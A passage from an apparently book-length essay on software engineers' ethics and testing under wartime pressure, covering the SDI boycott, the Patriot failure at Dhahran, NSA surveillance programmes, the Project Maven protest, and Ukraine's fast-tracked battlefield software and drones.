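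Physics Today reported that 53 of the 73 physics faculty at the University of Illinois had signed by the end of September. Its article *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* gave the national total in May 1986 as 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, with majorities in 59 physics departments. A Christian Science Monitor article from that October, excerpted alongside UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985), put the total at nearly 7,000, including almost 60% of the faculty in 20 leading physics departments.

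These are large numbers, but most people risked little by signing. Many would never have applied for SDI money anyway, and a tenured professor who turned it down kept the job. Staff at government and industrial laboratories usually had no say over where their funding came from, so a pledge there could have amounted to a promise to resign. Their organizers wrote a letter to Congress instead. Richard Ruquist, an engineer, left an SDI contractor in February 1987 so that he could criticize the programme. He wrote in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars* (Ruquist, 1988) that the decision had profoundly affected his family and career. Academics faced some pressure too. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defence, had told senators that he was not keen to see department money go to outspoken opponents of its aims, even for basic research.

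The pledge also went beyond what most physicists believed. In a poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, conducted for the Union of Concerned Scientists, respondents opposed deploying SDI systems by 62% to 23% but favoured basic laboratory research on them by 77% to 21%. Some people who shared the worries about SDI also disliked the boycott. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, urged extreme caution about putting pressure on colleagues who wanted to do the research.

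Professional societies had become more willing to take a side than the Association for Computing Machinery had been in 1969. Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* reports that about 7,000 members of the American Mathematical Society voted on a set of resolutions, and 57% backed one that refused SDI any support. This opposition did not leave the programme short of researchers. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* reports that at Cornell itself, the engineer J.R. Shealy used SDI money to grow semiconductor crystals. An SDI official pointed out that very little of the programme's work was basic research, so a boycott by physics departments could affect only a small part of it.

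### The Patriot at Dhahran

The US Army used a smaller missile defence system, the Patriot, in the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A nearby Patriot battery was there to stop such attacks but never fired. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to software. Its report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), is unusually good evidence for a wartime accident because the investigators checked the Army's explanation against the program itself.

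The Army had designed the Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. Batteries were meant to move often to avoid detection and run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf they stayed in fixed positions for days, waiting for missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound.

When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would be next and looked for it only in a small area around that point, called the range gate. To position the gate, the computer needed the missile's speed and the time. Its clock kept time as a whole number of tenths of a second, which the program converted into seconds.

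The fault lay in that conversion. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In binary it runs 0.000110011001100… without end. The computer's registers held 24 bits, so the rest was lost. GAO's figures match a value cut off after 23 binary places, which is 838,860/8,388,608. The error in each tick of the clock is then

0.1 − 838,860/8,388,608 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

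In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 times, and the errors add up to

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud covers several hundred metres in that time. GAO calculated how the error grew.

| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
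| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

GAO's distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour it gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be closer to 575 metres. Either way, the system lost its target once the gate had moved by half its width, which took about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100. GAO does not explain why the timing errors failed to cancel out. If the program had made the same error in both the earlier and the later time, the two would almost have cancelled, so some part of the calculation must have treated them differently.

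The Army was warned two weeks before the failure. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The Israelis had collected the data with portable recorders attached to their Patriots. American commanders had the same kind of recorder but did not use it because they feared it might shut the system down during an attack. The fear was reasonable, but it left the Army dependent on Israel for its best measurements.

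Officials in Huntsville thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours at a stretch. They still confirmed the loss of accuracy, corrected the program and released the new version on 16 February. They did not work out when the fault would become fatal, although the arithmetic was simple. A shift of 20% in eight hours is 2.5% an hour, which reaches 50% after 20 hours.

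On 21 February the office told users in a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming, but it did not specify how long was too long. Officials told GAO that they saw no need for more detail because they had presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. On 25 February, Alpha Battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud struck and killed the soldiers. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

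Transport, rather than testing, held up the fix. The office corrected and released the program in five days, but it took another ten to reach Dhahran because air and ground transport had to be arranged in wartime. In the simple model of testing time, people die each day that a useful tool is unavailable, and here delivery took up most of those days. Crews could have worked around the fault without waiting for the software by switching the system off and on, which reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. Doing so every eight hours would have taken a battery off watch for at most about 0.3% of the time. A message explaining this could have reached Dhahran days before the attack.

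GAO established why Alpha Battery did not engage the Scud, but did not show that the battery's missiles would have destroyed it. The people who maintained the Patriot were already defence staff, so the accident is weak evidence of how mobilization affects civilian programmers. It is better evidence about software whose users have changed how they work. The people in Huntsville still assumed that a battery would run for a few hours, which was sensible in Europe but no longer true in Saudi Arabia.

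The accident is also relevant to the argument over SDI. Patriot batteries could fight separately, but they shared the software that contained the clock error, so operating separately did not protect them from it. The Army changed that software six times during the conflict as it learned how Scuds behaved. Parnas had said there would never be time to make such corrections to a missile shield. Ordinary testing could easily have found this particular fault, however, for example by running a Patriot for a day and then giving it a simulated Scud to track. The Army did carry out an endurance test, which officials described to GAO in September 1991, seven months after the attack.

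## Surveillance after 11 September and the Project Maven protest, 2001–2018

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some engineers at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, believed that the agency had deliberately removed a safeguard from its software. The safeguard concerned the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress passed in 1978 after learning that the NSA had spied on Americans. The law required the agency to obtain a warrant from a secret court for surveillance inside the United States.

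### ThinThread

In the late 1990s a small NSA research group led by Edward Loomis worked on finding useful messages in internet traffic. Its prototype, ThinThread, reassembled raw bits into complete messages. It used metadata, the record of who contacted whom, to map networks of people so analysts could pick out a suspect group and ignore everyone else. Loomis said the research cost under $3 million in a 2013 FRONTLINE interview, *Edward Loomis*. By November 2000 the prototype was running at several field sites, and the agency's lawyers let a couple of dozen analysts see the results.

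Such a system would inevitably collect data on Americans. William Binney, the mathematician who designed the main algorithms, proposed that the software recognize Americans' identifiers, such as internet addresses, and encrypt them automatically. The surveillance court would hold the key, so analysts could learn a person's identity only with a warrant. Computer Weekly, which interviewed Binney, reports that FISA required this protection.

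According to Loomis, the NSA's lawyers thought the opposite. They doubted that software could reliably tell who was American and preferred manual checks. They also said that encrypting the identifiers would legally count as using a pen register, a device that records whom a person contacts, and would itself break the law. Loomis therefore did not order the feature. Binney had a programmer write it one weekend anyway, and Loomis found out only after he retired. The encryption worked in a small local test, but nobody gave the court a key. In August 2001, a month before the attacks, the NSA cancelled ThinThread in favour of Trailblazer, a much larger system that contractors were to build.

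After the attacks, the CIA's director asked the intelligence agencies for anything in their laboratories that might help, even if it was unfinished. Thomas Drake had started as a senior executive at the NSA on the morning of the attacks. He recalled in FRONTLINE's *Thomas Drake* that he proposed installing ThinThread at the 18 most important counter-terrorism sites. His superior replied that "they've gone with a different program".

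In Kirk and Wiser's documentary *United States of Secrets* (2014), Binney says the NSA used ThinThread in the new programme but "got rid of the section of the code" that encrypted Americans' details. Drake says the agency reused Mainway, an older component that linked telephone numbers into chains of contacts, and removed the protections that had kept American numbers out. Loomis believes some of the group's ideas survived under other names but its code disappeared when the programmers left. All three could be partly right if Mainway was already running separately, as Drake says it was. However, neither Binney nor Drake had clearance for the new programme, and both relied on what colleagues told them.

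Diane Roark, who oversaw the NSA for the Republican majority on the House Intelligence Committee, told Kirk and Wiser that she asked the agency's director, Michael Hayden, about five times why the protections were gone. She said he finally answered, "We have the power. We don't need them." Hayden remembers the meeting as awkward because Roark had no clearance for the programme, and recalls telling her that it was lawful and effective.

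In the agency's defence, Hayden later wrote in his memoir, *Playing to the Edge* (2016), that ThinThread had elegant features but could not cope with the NSA's volume of traffic. For the new programme, managers also reviewed the choice of targets, staff had special training, and the NSA's inspector general checked a sample of target files and found no evidence of intentional misuse. These were real safeguards, but all of them were inside the agency, whereas Binney's design would have given the key to a court.

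The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004) might have settled some of this. Binney, Loomis, Roark and another colleague, Kirk Wiebe, had prompted the audit with a complaint in 2002. But they had to leave out classified information, so the complaint accused the NSA of wasting money on Trailblazer and did not mention surveillance of Americans. NSA managers replied that the draft report contained wrong or misleading information, and censors removed most of the text before release. In one legible passage, testers in March 2002 wanted ThinThread documented before it was deployed, which gives some support to the agency's view that it was not ready. Loomis agrees that nobody outside the small team could have maintained the code.

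The NSA had rejected the encryption and cancelled ThinThread before the attacks, so the emergency did not remove an approved safeguard from a working system, contrary to what short versions of the story suggest. The larger change was in how the agency interpreted the law. Since 1996, Loomis had gone to 34 meetings with NSA lawyers and overseers to ask for looser rules on internet traffic, without success. Three days after the attacks, the lawyers asked him what could have prevented them. By October, the agency was collecting far more than he had requested.

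Binney and Wiebe retired at the end of that month because, Binney said, they could not be accessories to crimes. Loomis also left, but out of anger at the cancellation. For years he refused to believe what the others told him about the programme. Drake stayed and telephoned an NSA lawyer, Vito Potenza. By Drake's account, Potenza said the White House had approved everything and told him to stop asking questions. Potenza told Kirk and Wiser that, because everyone was so worried about the next attack, he would certainly have sent away someone without clearance who made such a charge.

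Many witnesses asked the auditors not to name them because they feared reprisals from NSA management. According to Eddington, a critic of the agency, Drake was the audit's key source. The Justice Department later charged him under the Espionage Act, and POGO's *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste* notes that most of those charges concerned documents connected with his help to the auditors. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2011, and Drake pleaded guilty to a minor computer offence.

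### Forty-five days at a time

President Bush signed the first authorization for the new programme on 4 October 2001. It let the NSA intercept international calls and messages without a warrant if there was a reasonable basis to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an allied group. It also covered activities that the government kept secret for longer, including the bulk collection of telephone and internet metadata. Each authorization usually lasted about 45 days, and the president had to sign another to continue the programme. The last one expired on 1 February 2007, which implies that he signed more than forty.

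The inspectors general's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) describes how the programme was renewed. CIA analysts wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat, at first without knowing its purpose. The CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph, originally provided by a senior White House official, that recommended continuing the surveillance. CIA lawyers then checked whether the memo made a compelling case for renewal. If it did not, they asked the analysts for revisions or more information about the threat. No CIA director ever declined to sign the memo. Staff who worked on the later assessments called them the "scary memos" and understood that the programme was likely to continue if they identified a threat.

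The threat was real, and analysts said the evidence for it was overwhelming, but that did not show that the surveillance programme reduced it. The CIA had no procedure for measuring whether the programme's reports were useful. At the FBI, most leads from the programme had no connection with terrorism, although many agents thought them worth checking. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the information had value in some investigations but generally played a limited role. Hayden made a stronger claim, that the programme would almost certainly have identified two of the hijackers if it had existed before September 2001.

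The legal check depended on John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel and the only lawyer there with access to the programme until he left in May 2003. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, did not know about it. The office normally has other lawyers review every opinion, much as programmers review each other's changes, but nobody there could review Yoo's. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the first authorization on the day he learned of the programme. Yoo's first opinion directly on its legality is dated 2 November, four weeks later. According to emptywheel's *Warrantless Wiretap Memos Timeline*, the president signed the second authorization the same day.

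Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless searches to protect national security. The opinion did not mention a section of FISA that lifts the warrant requirement for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply for the rest of a war. It also left out *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Yoo described some of the programme's activities inaccurately as well.

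Others with a duty to check the programme relied on this work. Hayden took the attorney general's signature as assurance that the programme was lawful. The presiding judge was the only member of the surveillance court who knew of it. When Colleen Kollar-Kotelly took over that post in May 2002 and asked questions, Yoo answered in a letter that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) has since released. Ashcroft asked the White House to give his deputy and chief of staff access to the programme, without success.

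### The threat to resign

The legal assessment changed when new lawyers reviewed the programme. Patrick Philbin took over Yoo's role in 2003 and was raising concerns with Ashcroft by August. Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, joined him in October, and both men concluded that parts of the programme had no adequate legal basis. Goldsmith objected particularly to collecting data about the e-mails of tens of millions of Americans, according to Kirk and Wiser. James Comey, the deputy attorney general, learned of the programme early in 2004 and agreed with them.

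On 4 March 2004, a week before the current authorization expired, Ashcroft went into hospital with severe pancreatitis and Comey took over his powers. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, asked for a 30-day extension, but Goldsmith refused to recommend one. At a meeting on 9 March, Vice President Cheney warned Comey that refusing to approve the renewal would risk "thousands" of lives, a claim that nobody in the room could easily test.

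The next evening Gonzales and the president's chief of staff took the papers to Ashcroft's hospital room. Ashcroft told them that he shared the legal concerns, and that Comey was the attorney general now. On 11 March the president renewed the programme, with Gonzales certifying it instead. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, drafted resignation letters. Mueller also wrote that the FBI would withdraw from the programme. Comey and Mueller each spoke to the president on 12 March, and on 17 March he modified some activities and stopped others that the department considered unlawful.

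This refusal worked within a week because senior officials made it. Losing the FBI's director and the Justice Department's leadership at the same time would have been hard to explain to the public in an election year, whereas three NSA engineers had retired in 2001 without attracting any attention. Even so, the officials compromised. Comey let the FBI keep cooperating while the argument continued, because Goldsmith advised that the president's reading of the law was binding on them. In July 2004 the surveillance court also let the NSA resume one of the activities they had stopped, the bulk collection of internet metadata, under FISA's rules for pen registers. The NSA's lawyers had once cited the same category against Binney's encryption.

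The expiry dates did help, because a deadline forced the White House to ask for a signature that the objectors could refuse. But there had been about twenty authorizations by then, and none of the earlier renewals had exposed the problem. Suppose that a reviewer has a 10% chance of noticing a legal flaw at each renewal. If twenty different people each look at it afresh, the chance that at least one of them notices is

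1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

If one person rereads his own opinion twenty times, his chance of finding a flaw may stay close to 10%, because he will probably overlook the same things each time. These numbers are invented, but Philbin found serious flaws within about three months of Yoo's departure, after almost two years of renewals.

Secrecy also kept specialists away. No Justice Department lawyer who prosecuted terrorism cases had access until mid-2004, although the department had known since 2002 that the programme could affect what it had to disclose to defendants. Members of Congress who attended briefings could not bring staff. Hayden says none of them suggested stopping the programme, but Nancy Pelosi, then leader of the House Democrats, says she made her disagreement clear in March 2004.

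Repeated renewals can also make an earlier signature look like evidence for approving the next one. The authorization of 11 March stated that the attorney general had already approved the same activities. Ashcroft objected, and wrote in May that he had been certifying the programme while mistaken about what it did. Each renewal had built on the last, as the reviews before the loss of Challenger had.

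The expiry dates did not make the powers temporary either. In 2008 Congress gave the government broader authority to intercept international communications than it had claimed under the publicly acknowledged part of the programme, though the court now had a role. The public had learned of the warrantless interception only in December 2005, from the New York Times. A lawsuit by the newspaper forced the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) to release part of its fuller report.

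### The telephone companies and Qwest

The NSA needed the telephone companies' cooperation because the calls and records were on their networks. The Offices of Inspectors General noted that no law required the attorney general to certify the programme, but Gonzales told them it was important for the cooperating companies to know that the attorney general had approved it. The certification therefore reassured companies that could not check the legal opinion behind it.

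In May 2006 USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had given the NSA the call records of tens of millions of customers, and that Qwest had refused. Verizon and BellSouth denied having a contract to supply the records, and the newspaper said a few weeks later that it could not confirm that they had one. The lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, confirmed the refusal. He said Nacchio had asked in autumn 2001 whether the government had a warrant, learned that it had none, and concluded that handing over the records would break telecommunications law.

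Nacchio was by then facing trial for insider trading, which is a reason to be cautious about his account. In court papers unsealed in 2007, he also claimed that Qwest had turned down an NSA request in February 2001, more than six months before the attacks, and had lost government contracts as punishment. If so, the agency's demands on companies predated the emergency. But censors had blacked out what the NSA wanted, so the request may have been quite different from those made after the attacks. The jury convicted Nacchio without hearing the claim of retaliation.

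I find the original report of Qwest's refusal credible because it relied on several people familiar with the refusal and nobody from Qwest contradicted it. It is much less certain that the company was punished for refusing. The law of 2008 eventually protected cooperating companies against customers' lawsuits.

### Project Maven

In 2018 Google's own staff put pressure on the company over its work on Project Maven. The Pentagon had started the project in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. Google supplied software to recognize objects such as vehicles in the footage. American forces were still fighting in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, but most people at Google had no reason to feel in danger, and the government had not called up any of them.

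Few employees knew about the contract until colleagues raised it on internal forums and Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. Google said that the software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only. Staff replied in a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war", and asked the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology. More than 3,100 people had signed by early April and about 4,000 by mid-May, when Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees had resigned. The signatories made up roughly one in twenty of the some 85,000 employees of Google's parent company.

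Bloomberg reported that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build an "air gap", a physical separation between computers that Google needed to compete for sensitive government contracts. Each of them probably had more leverage than a typical signer of the letter, because few others could do the work they refused, whereas most signers did not work on Maven.

On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not design AI for weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google would also avoid technologies that were likely to cause overall harm or whose purpose violated international law and human rights. But it would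 keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

The principles promised less than the employees' letter had asked for. Google itself decided whether a technology's main purpose was to serve as a weapon, and software that finds vehicles in drone footage could be classed either way. Google could also easily withdraw the promise, and it dropped the list of banned uses in 2025, before agreeing to new work for the Pentagon. Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir.

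The protesters still achieved more than the NSA's engineers had, and peace was only one reason. Google's staff could read about the contract in the press, discuss it with thousands of colleagues and find another well-paid job without losing a security clearance. Binney and Drake could not lawfully have circulated a petition about a classified programme even without the attacks. Comparing the two cases therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from fear and how much from secrecy.

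### What AI professionals thought of military work

The petition also doesn't show what the 95% who didn't sign it thought. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed a broader group in late 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They invited researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 replied, about 17% of those invited. Of these, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. About 20% strongly opposed work on military surveillance, and only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Maven was closer to surveillance than to autonomous weapons, so many researchers who opposed work on the weapons might have accepted it.

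In a smaller survey published in 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked 160 American AI professionals how they felt about research funded by the Defense Department. About three-quarters were positive or neutral. Those with doubts worried most about how the department would use their work.

In 2022, the RAND Corporation published a study comparing software engineers at three large Silicon Valley companies with engineers at defence contractors and graduates of leading computer science departments. Most people in every group were comfortable with a range of military uses of AI, but about a third of the Silicon Valley engineers were uncomfortable with lethal ones. Most respondents also supported using military force against foreign aggression. This suggests some objectors would change their minds if their own country were attacked, but the respondents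 were answering a hypothetical question, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

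## Ukraine's weapons and battlefield software, 2022–2026

Russia's invasion on 24 February 2022 made the hypothetical question in RAND's survey real for Ukrainian programmers. According to Pallardy's *Ukraine's IT Pros Tell Their Stories of Bombing & Business Continuity*, about 285,000 people worked in the country's IT sector at the time. Some enlisted, and others built tools for soldiers or for civilians under attack. Many went back to their usual jobs within weeks and gave money. One industry association said it had raised $24 million for the army and for aid in the first ten days.

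The twenty or so volunteers of the "IT unit" were among those who enlisted. *Inside the 'IT unit'* (Walt, 2022) describes a visit in May 2022 to their base in Mukachevo, some 700 miles from the fighting. The volunteers came from companies that normally competed with each other, and much of their work was not programming. They built radio antennae and repeaters from parts they found in local markets, and they set up Starlink satellite terminals. They painted the bright white terminals to hide them from Russian drones, and when the paint chipped, they had a local company sew camouflage covers.

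They also chose a system for detecting and jamming drones. Dmytro Savchenko, an associate director at the software company SoftServe, said that an operator who loses one drone flies another, so "the most successful scenario is where you can shoot the operator". Enemy drone operators are soldiers and lawful targets, so the remark is not evidence of moral disengagement. But three months earlier Savchenko had been managing commercial software projects, which don't involve considering whom to kill.

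### An app released in a day

The air-raid app Air Alert went from idea to first release in one day. Stepan Tanasiychuk, who runs the web and mobile development company Stfalcon, had noticed that people in the residential districts of large cities could hardly hear the street sirens, especially at night. He wanted an app that would sound even on a silenced phone. Ajax Systems, which makes burglar alarms, helped build it, and the Ministry of Digital Transformation put the developers in touch with regional governments.

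Stfalcon's *Air Alert App Development for Real-Time Emergency Notifications in Ukraine* dates the app's first working version to 27 February, the fourth day of the war. The next day the app was sending alerts in the Vinnytsia and Khmelnytskyi regions and had 40,000 users. It had 140,000 by its official release on 1 March, and the remaining regions joined within days. Stfalcon found it harder to get every regional administration to take part than to program the app.

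The team kept some ordinary checks despite the speed. Two testers worked on the project, and two regions tried the app before the rest. This resembled a staged release in peacetime, although the regions may simply have joined in the order in which officials answered. Stfalcon does not mention an outside security audit, and there was hardly time for one. The developers limited possible damage in other ways. The app required no registration and collected no personal data or locations, so an intruder would have had little to steal. Stfalcon also told users to keep listening to the sirens, because the app needs an internet connection and depends on an official in each region to pass on the alarm.

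Under the simple model of testing time, there was a strong case for releasing the Air Alert app with almost no testing. Each day without it left people asleep during attacks, while a failure mostly returned them to the sirens they had before. But faults became more dangerous as people came to rely on the app. By its third anniversary, it had 27 million downloads and more than 6.5 million daily users, according to Ajax Systems' *Three years of the Air Alert app*.

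A banner in the app also helped to raise more than 10 million hryvnias for reconnaissance drones. This second use was a mild case of function creep, because users could ignore the banner. The government's Diia app changed more. More than 18.5 million people had installed it for digital documents and public services, and shortly after the invasion the government added a way to submit photographs and locations of Russian troops. The German Marshall Fund's *How the War Makes Ukraine Leap Forward in Digitalization* adds that more than 433,000 people used a separate chatbot for such reports, which went to the army's battlefield map after intelligence officers had processed them.

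These reports helped Ukraine's army defend its towns, but they put civilians at risk. A person who passes on troop positions may lose legal protection from attack while doing so, and a Russian soldier who finds Diia on a phone may suspect its owner of spying. Volunteer hackers and the face-recognition company Clearview AI made civilian and military work harder to tell apart in other ways.

### Delta

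Soldiers relied on Delta, the army's digital battlefield map, for years before the state formally approved it. Engineers from Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that had helped the army with surveillance drones since 2014, began building it in 2016 for troops in the Donbas. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Forces to introduce Delta system which gives advantage over occupiers* (2023) cites a co-founder of the group as saying that almost every unit in the battles for Kyiv in spring 2022 used the program. The government approved Delta on 4 February 2023, and all the defence forces officially adopted it in August 2024.

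*Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, traces this history. Delta's lead developer said the team released more than 30 updates in 2022, about one every twelve days. Some addressed problems soldiers had reported. Ukrainian drone crews had been jamming each other and competing for radio frequencies, so the developers added a shared flight schedule. Another tool identifies Ukrainian drones so that troops don't shoot down their own.

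Security was harder to improve in this way. Soldiers opened Delta on their own or donated phones, which the army did not control. On 17 December 2022, the defence ministry's innovation centre reported an attack on Delta's users. *UAC-0142 APT targets Ukraine's Delta military intelligence program* (Paganini, 2022) explains that the attackers sent messages from a ministry employee's mailbox, telling users to update their Delta certificates. The messages led to data-stealing malware. The attackers had plainly broken into the mailbox, but that does not show that they reached Delta itself.

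Delta had been in wide use for most of a year by then. Its developers later created a secure, encrypted area on soldiers' phones that the army can erase remotely if a phone is lost, although CSIS described using it as voluntary. The Kyiv Independent reported in *Ukraine to introduce Delta situational awareness system for military* (2023) that the government's approval in February 2023 also let Delta run on servers abroad to protect it from Russian cyberattacks.

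Each enemy object on Delta's map comes with an image and details of its source, so a gunner who doubts a report can contact the person who made it. But an intruder who copied those details could expose that person, and Delta never deletes data.

Delta has also left less time to question a target before firing. A Ukrainian chief of staff quoted in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* said that at least 20 minutes used to pass between a unit's report of an enemy position and the first artillery fire, and that it now takes three to five. Much of the time saved was probably spent waiting rather than checking, though the article does not break down the 20 minutes. Faster fire can also save soldiers who are being shelled.

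Artificial intelligence now finds some of the targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, said it could identify 70% of enemy targets in video within two seconds, according to Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces*. That figure measures how many real targets the software finds, not how often it marks a tractor or an ambulance as a military vehicle, which matters more to civilians. Janes reports that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, forces using Delta destroy more than 2,000 targets a day. If 1% of those were mistakes that nobody caught, forces would destroy more than 20 wrong targets a day.

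NATO officers also tested Delta at an exercise in July 2024, checking whether it could exchange data with allied systems, using five technical standards in thirteen areas. This was a serious outside review of compatibility, but it did not assess whether Delta's map identified targets correctly.

### Drone makers in kitchens and companies

Drones attracted many more civilians than Delta did. Zarembo and Csernatoni (2024), in *Civil Society as Arms Producer*, studied the people who made them in 2022 and 2023. In January and February 2024 they searched Ukrainian media and manufacturers' websites for the names of producers and models. They recorded each producer's type, its drones and, where possible, how it paid for its work. After dropping models with too little reliable information, they had 38 producers, 31 commercial and seven nonprofit. They then used social network analysis software to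 map the links between producers and types of drone.

The armed forces had approved only seven drone models at the start of the full-scale invasion. By 2023 they had approved 62. In the first eighteen months the state adopted some twenty laws and regulations that helped production grow a hundredfold. (Ukraine's defence ministry has since said that there were seven drone *manufacturers* at the start, so one of the two accounts may have mixed up companies and models.)

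The study found that the commercial label often meant little. The owner of Eskadron, which had 15% of the market for first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2023, said the company did not expect to recover its founders' $200,000. The pilot of these small drones steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Volunteers assembled them in kitchens and garages, using imported parts and ready-made plans. One team in western Ukraine could make 15 a day, and a 15-year-old schoolboy led another that reportedly made 30 a month. More than 9,000 people signed up for a free online course in drone engineering, and over 1,200 completed it.

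Zarembo and Csernatoni's database shows how fast civilians entered arms production, but it doesn't directly measure ethics or safety because it has no records of accidents, test results or refusals. It also covers only producers that were willing to be known, while hundreds of small workshops avoided attention. Zarembo and Csernatoni also write that volunteers helped make the growing automation of lethal drones seem normal, but this is an interpretation that they did not test.

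### Approval in two weeks

The state made it easier for these producers to supply the military by dropping most of its approval process. CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology* compares the approval stages before and after the invasion. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, interviewed officials, soldiers and companies for the report.

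| Stage | Before 2022 | After the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the army needs | 3–6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Concept and prototype | 3–20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
| Testing and approval | 1–2 years | Up to 3 months; often under 2 weeks for drones |
| Contract | 6–12 months | 1–6 months |
| Production and delivery | 2–5 years | 3–12 months |

Before 2022, a new weapon went through factory tests, and then a military commission held state trials and compared the results with the original requirements. The weapon then received a NATO supply code and approval for use. Since the invasion, a new system has needed only the approval for use, for which the manufacturer submits five documents, including test results. For drones and jamming equipment, a directorate of the General Staff runs the tests and issues the approval itself. The approval is valid only in wartime,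 and officials expect manufacturers to complete the full procedure afterwards.

Much of what disappeared had little to do with safety. According to former defence minister Oleksii Reznikov, the old system met only 13% of the army's requests for new or upgraded equipment between 2014 and 2020. About a fifth of the research projects under way in 2020 had lasted twenty years or more and produced almost nothing, and officials told CSIS that many were used for corruption. In December 2022 Reznikov said that approving one or two drones had once taken up to two years, while the new system had approved seven in a month (Egypt Independent, *Ukraine's army says its drone approval process has been streamlined*).

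Some peacetime rules had become dangerous. One required drones to carry their operators' contact details, dev.ua reports, so any Russian who picked up a drone would have had them. The defence ministry suspended many flight and maintenance rules for small drones until three months after martial law ends, so nobody has to justify the exemption separately while martial law lasts.

Other changes removed quality checks. In October 2023 the government shortened drone approvals again, from months to days, but kept joint tests with the manufacturer. Fedorov complained that officials had tested products for a long time and "a lot of unnecessary meetings were held", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Days instead of months* (2023). In February 2025 the government let the armed forces accept drones without a state inspector, based on a quality certificate from the manufacturer, according to UNN's *The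 government has allowed the acceptance of UAVs and electronic warfare equipment*.

A further change on 2 March 2026 let manufacturers approve their own technical specifications. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification* that manufacturers now bear full responsibility for them. That responsibility may deter a company from selling bad drones, but the same company sets the standard, certifies that each drone meets it, and sells the drone. By then Ukraine had more than 500 drone manufacturers, and soldiers could compare their products. Being able to compare them gives soldiers some protection against drones that fail, but it gives much less protection against drones that work well and hit the wrong person.

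Two state programmes helped the new manufacturers reach the army. Army of Drones began on 1 July 2022 as an appeal for money to buy 200 reconnaissance drones. By mid-June 2023 it had supplied 12,531 drones of various types, and it grew into a wider policy of faster approvals and training for operators. Brave1, which the digital ministry leads, runs competitions and hackathons where soldiers explain what they need and start-ups offer solutions. Both programmes exist to get more equipment to the front, and review is not their main purpose.

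### What soldiers' reports catch

Reports from soldiers have replaced much of the lengthy testing. Private companies pay for a prototype themselves, and units try it in combat, sometimes with the engineers nearby. Soldiers can report a fault to the developer the same day, and a new version of the software can follow within days or weeks. This kind of feedback was missing at Dhahran in 1991, when the people maintaining the Patriot did not know how long its crews were running it.

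The method works well for problems such as jamming and missed targets. Ukrainian military personnel told CSIS that navigation and targeting software had raised the success rate of cheap strike drones from about 20% to as much as 70%, because it compensates for jamming and for pilots' inexperience or fear. The software may also protect bystanders, since a drone that loses its target still comes down somewhere with its explosive.

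Soldiers report far fewer of the mistakes that harm other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone loses its target on 30% of flights. The chance that a crew sees this at least once in ten flights is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

Now suppose that the drone hits a civilian on one flight in 500, and that the crew recognizes the mistake one time in five. The chance of even one report in 100 flights is

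1 − (1 − 1/2,500)^100 ≈ 4%

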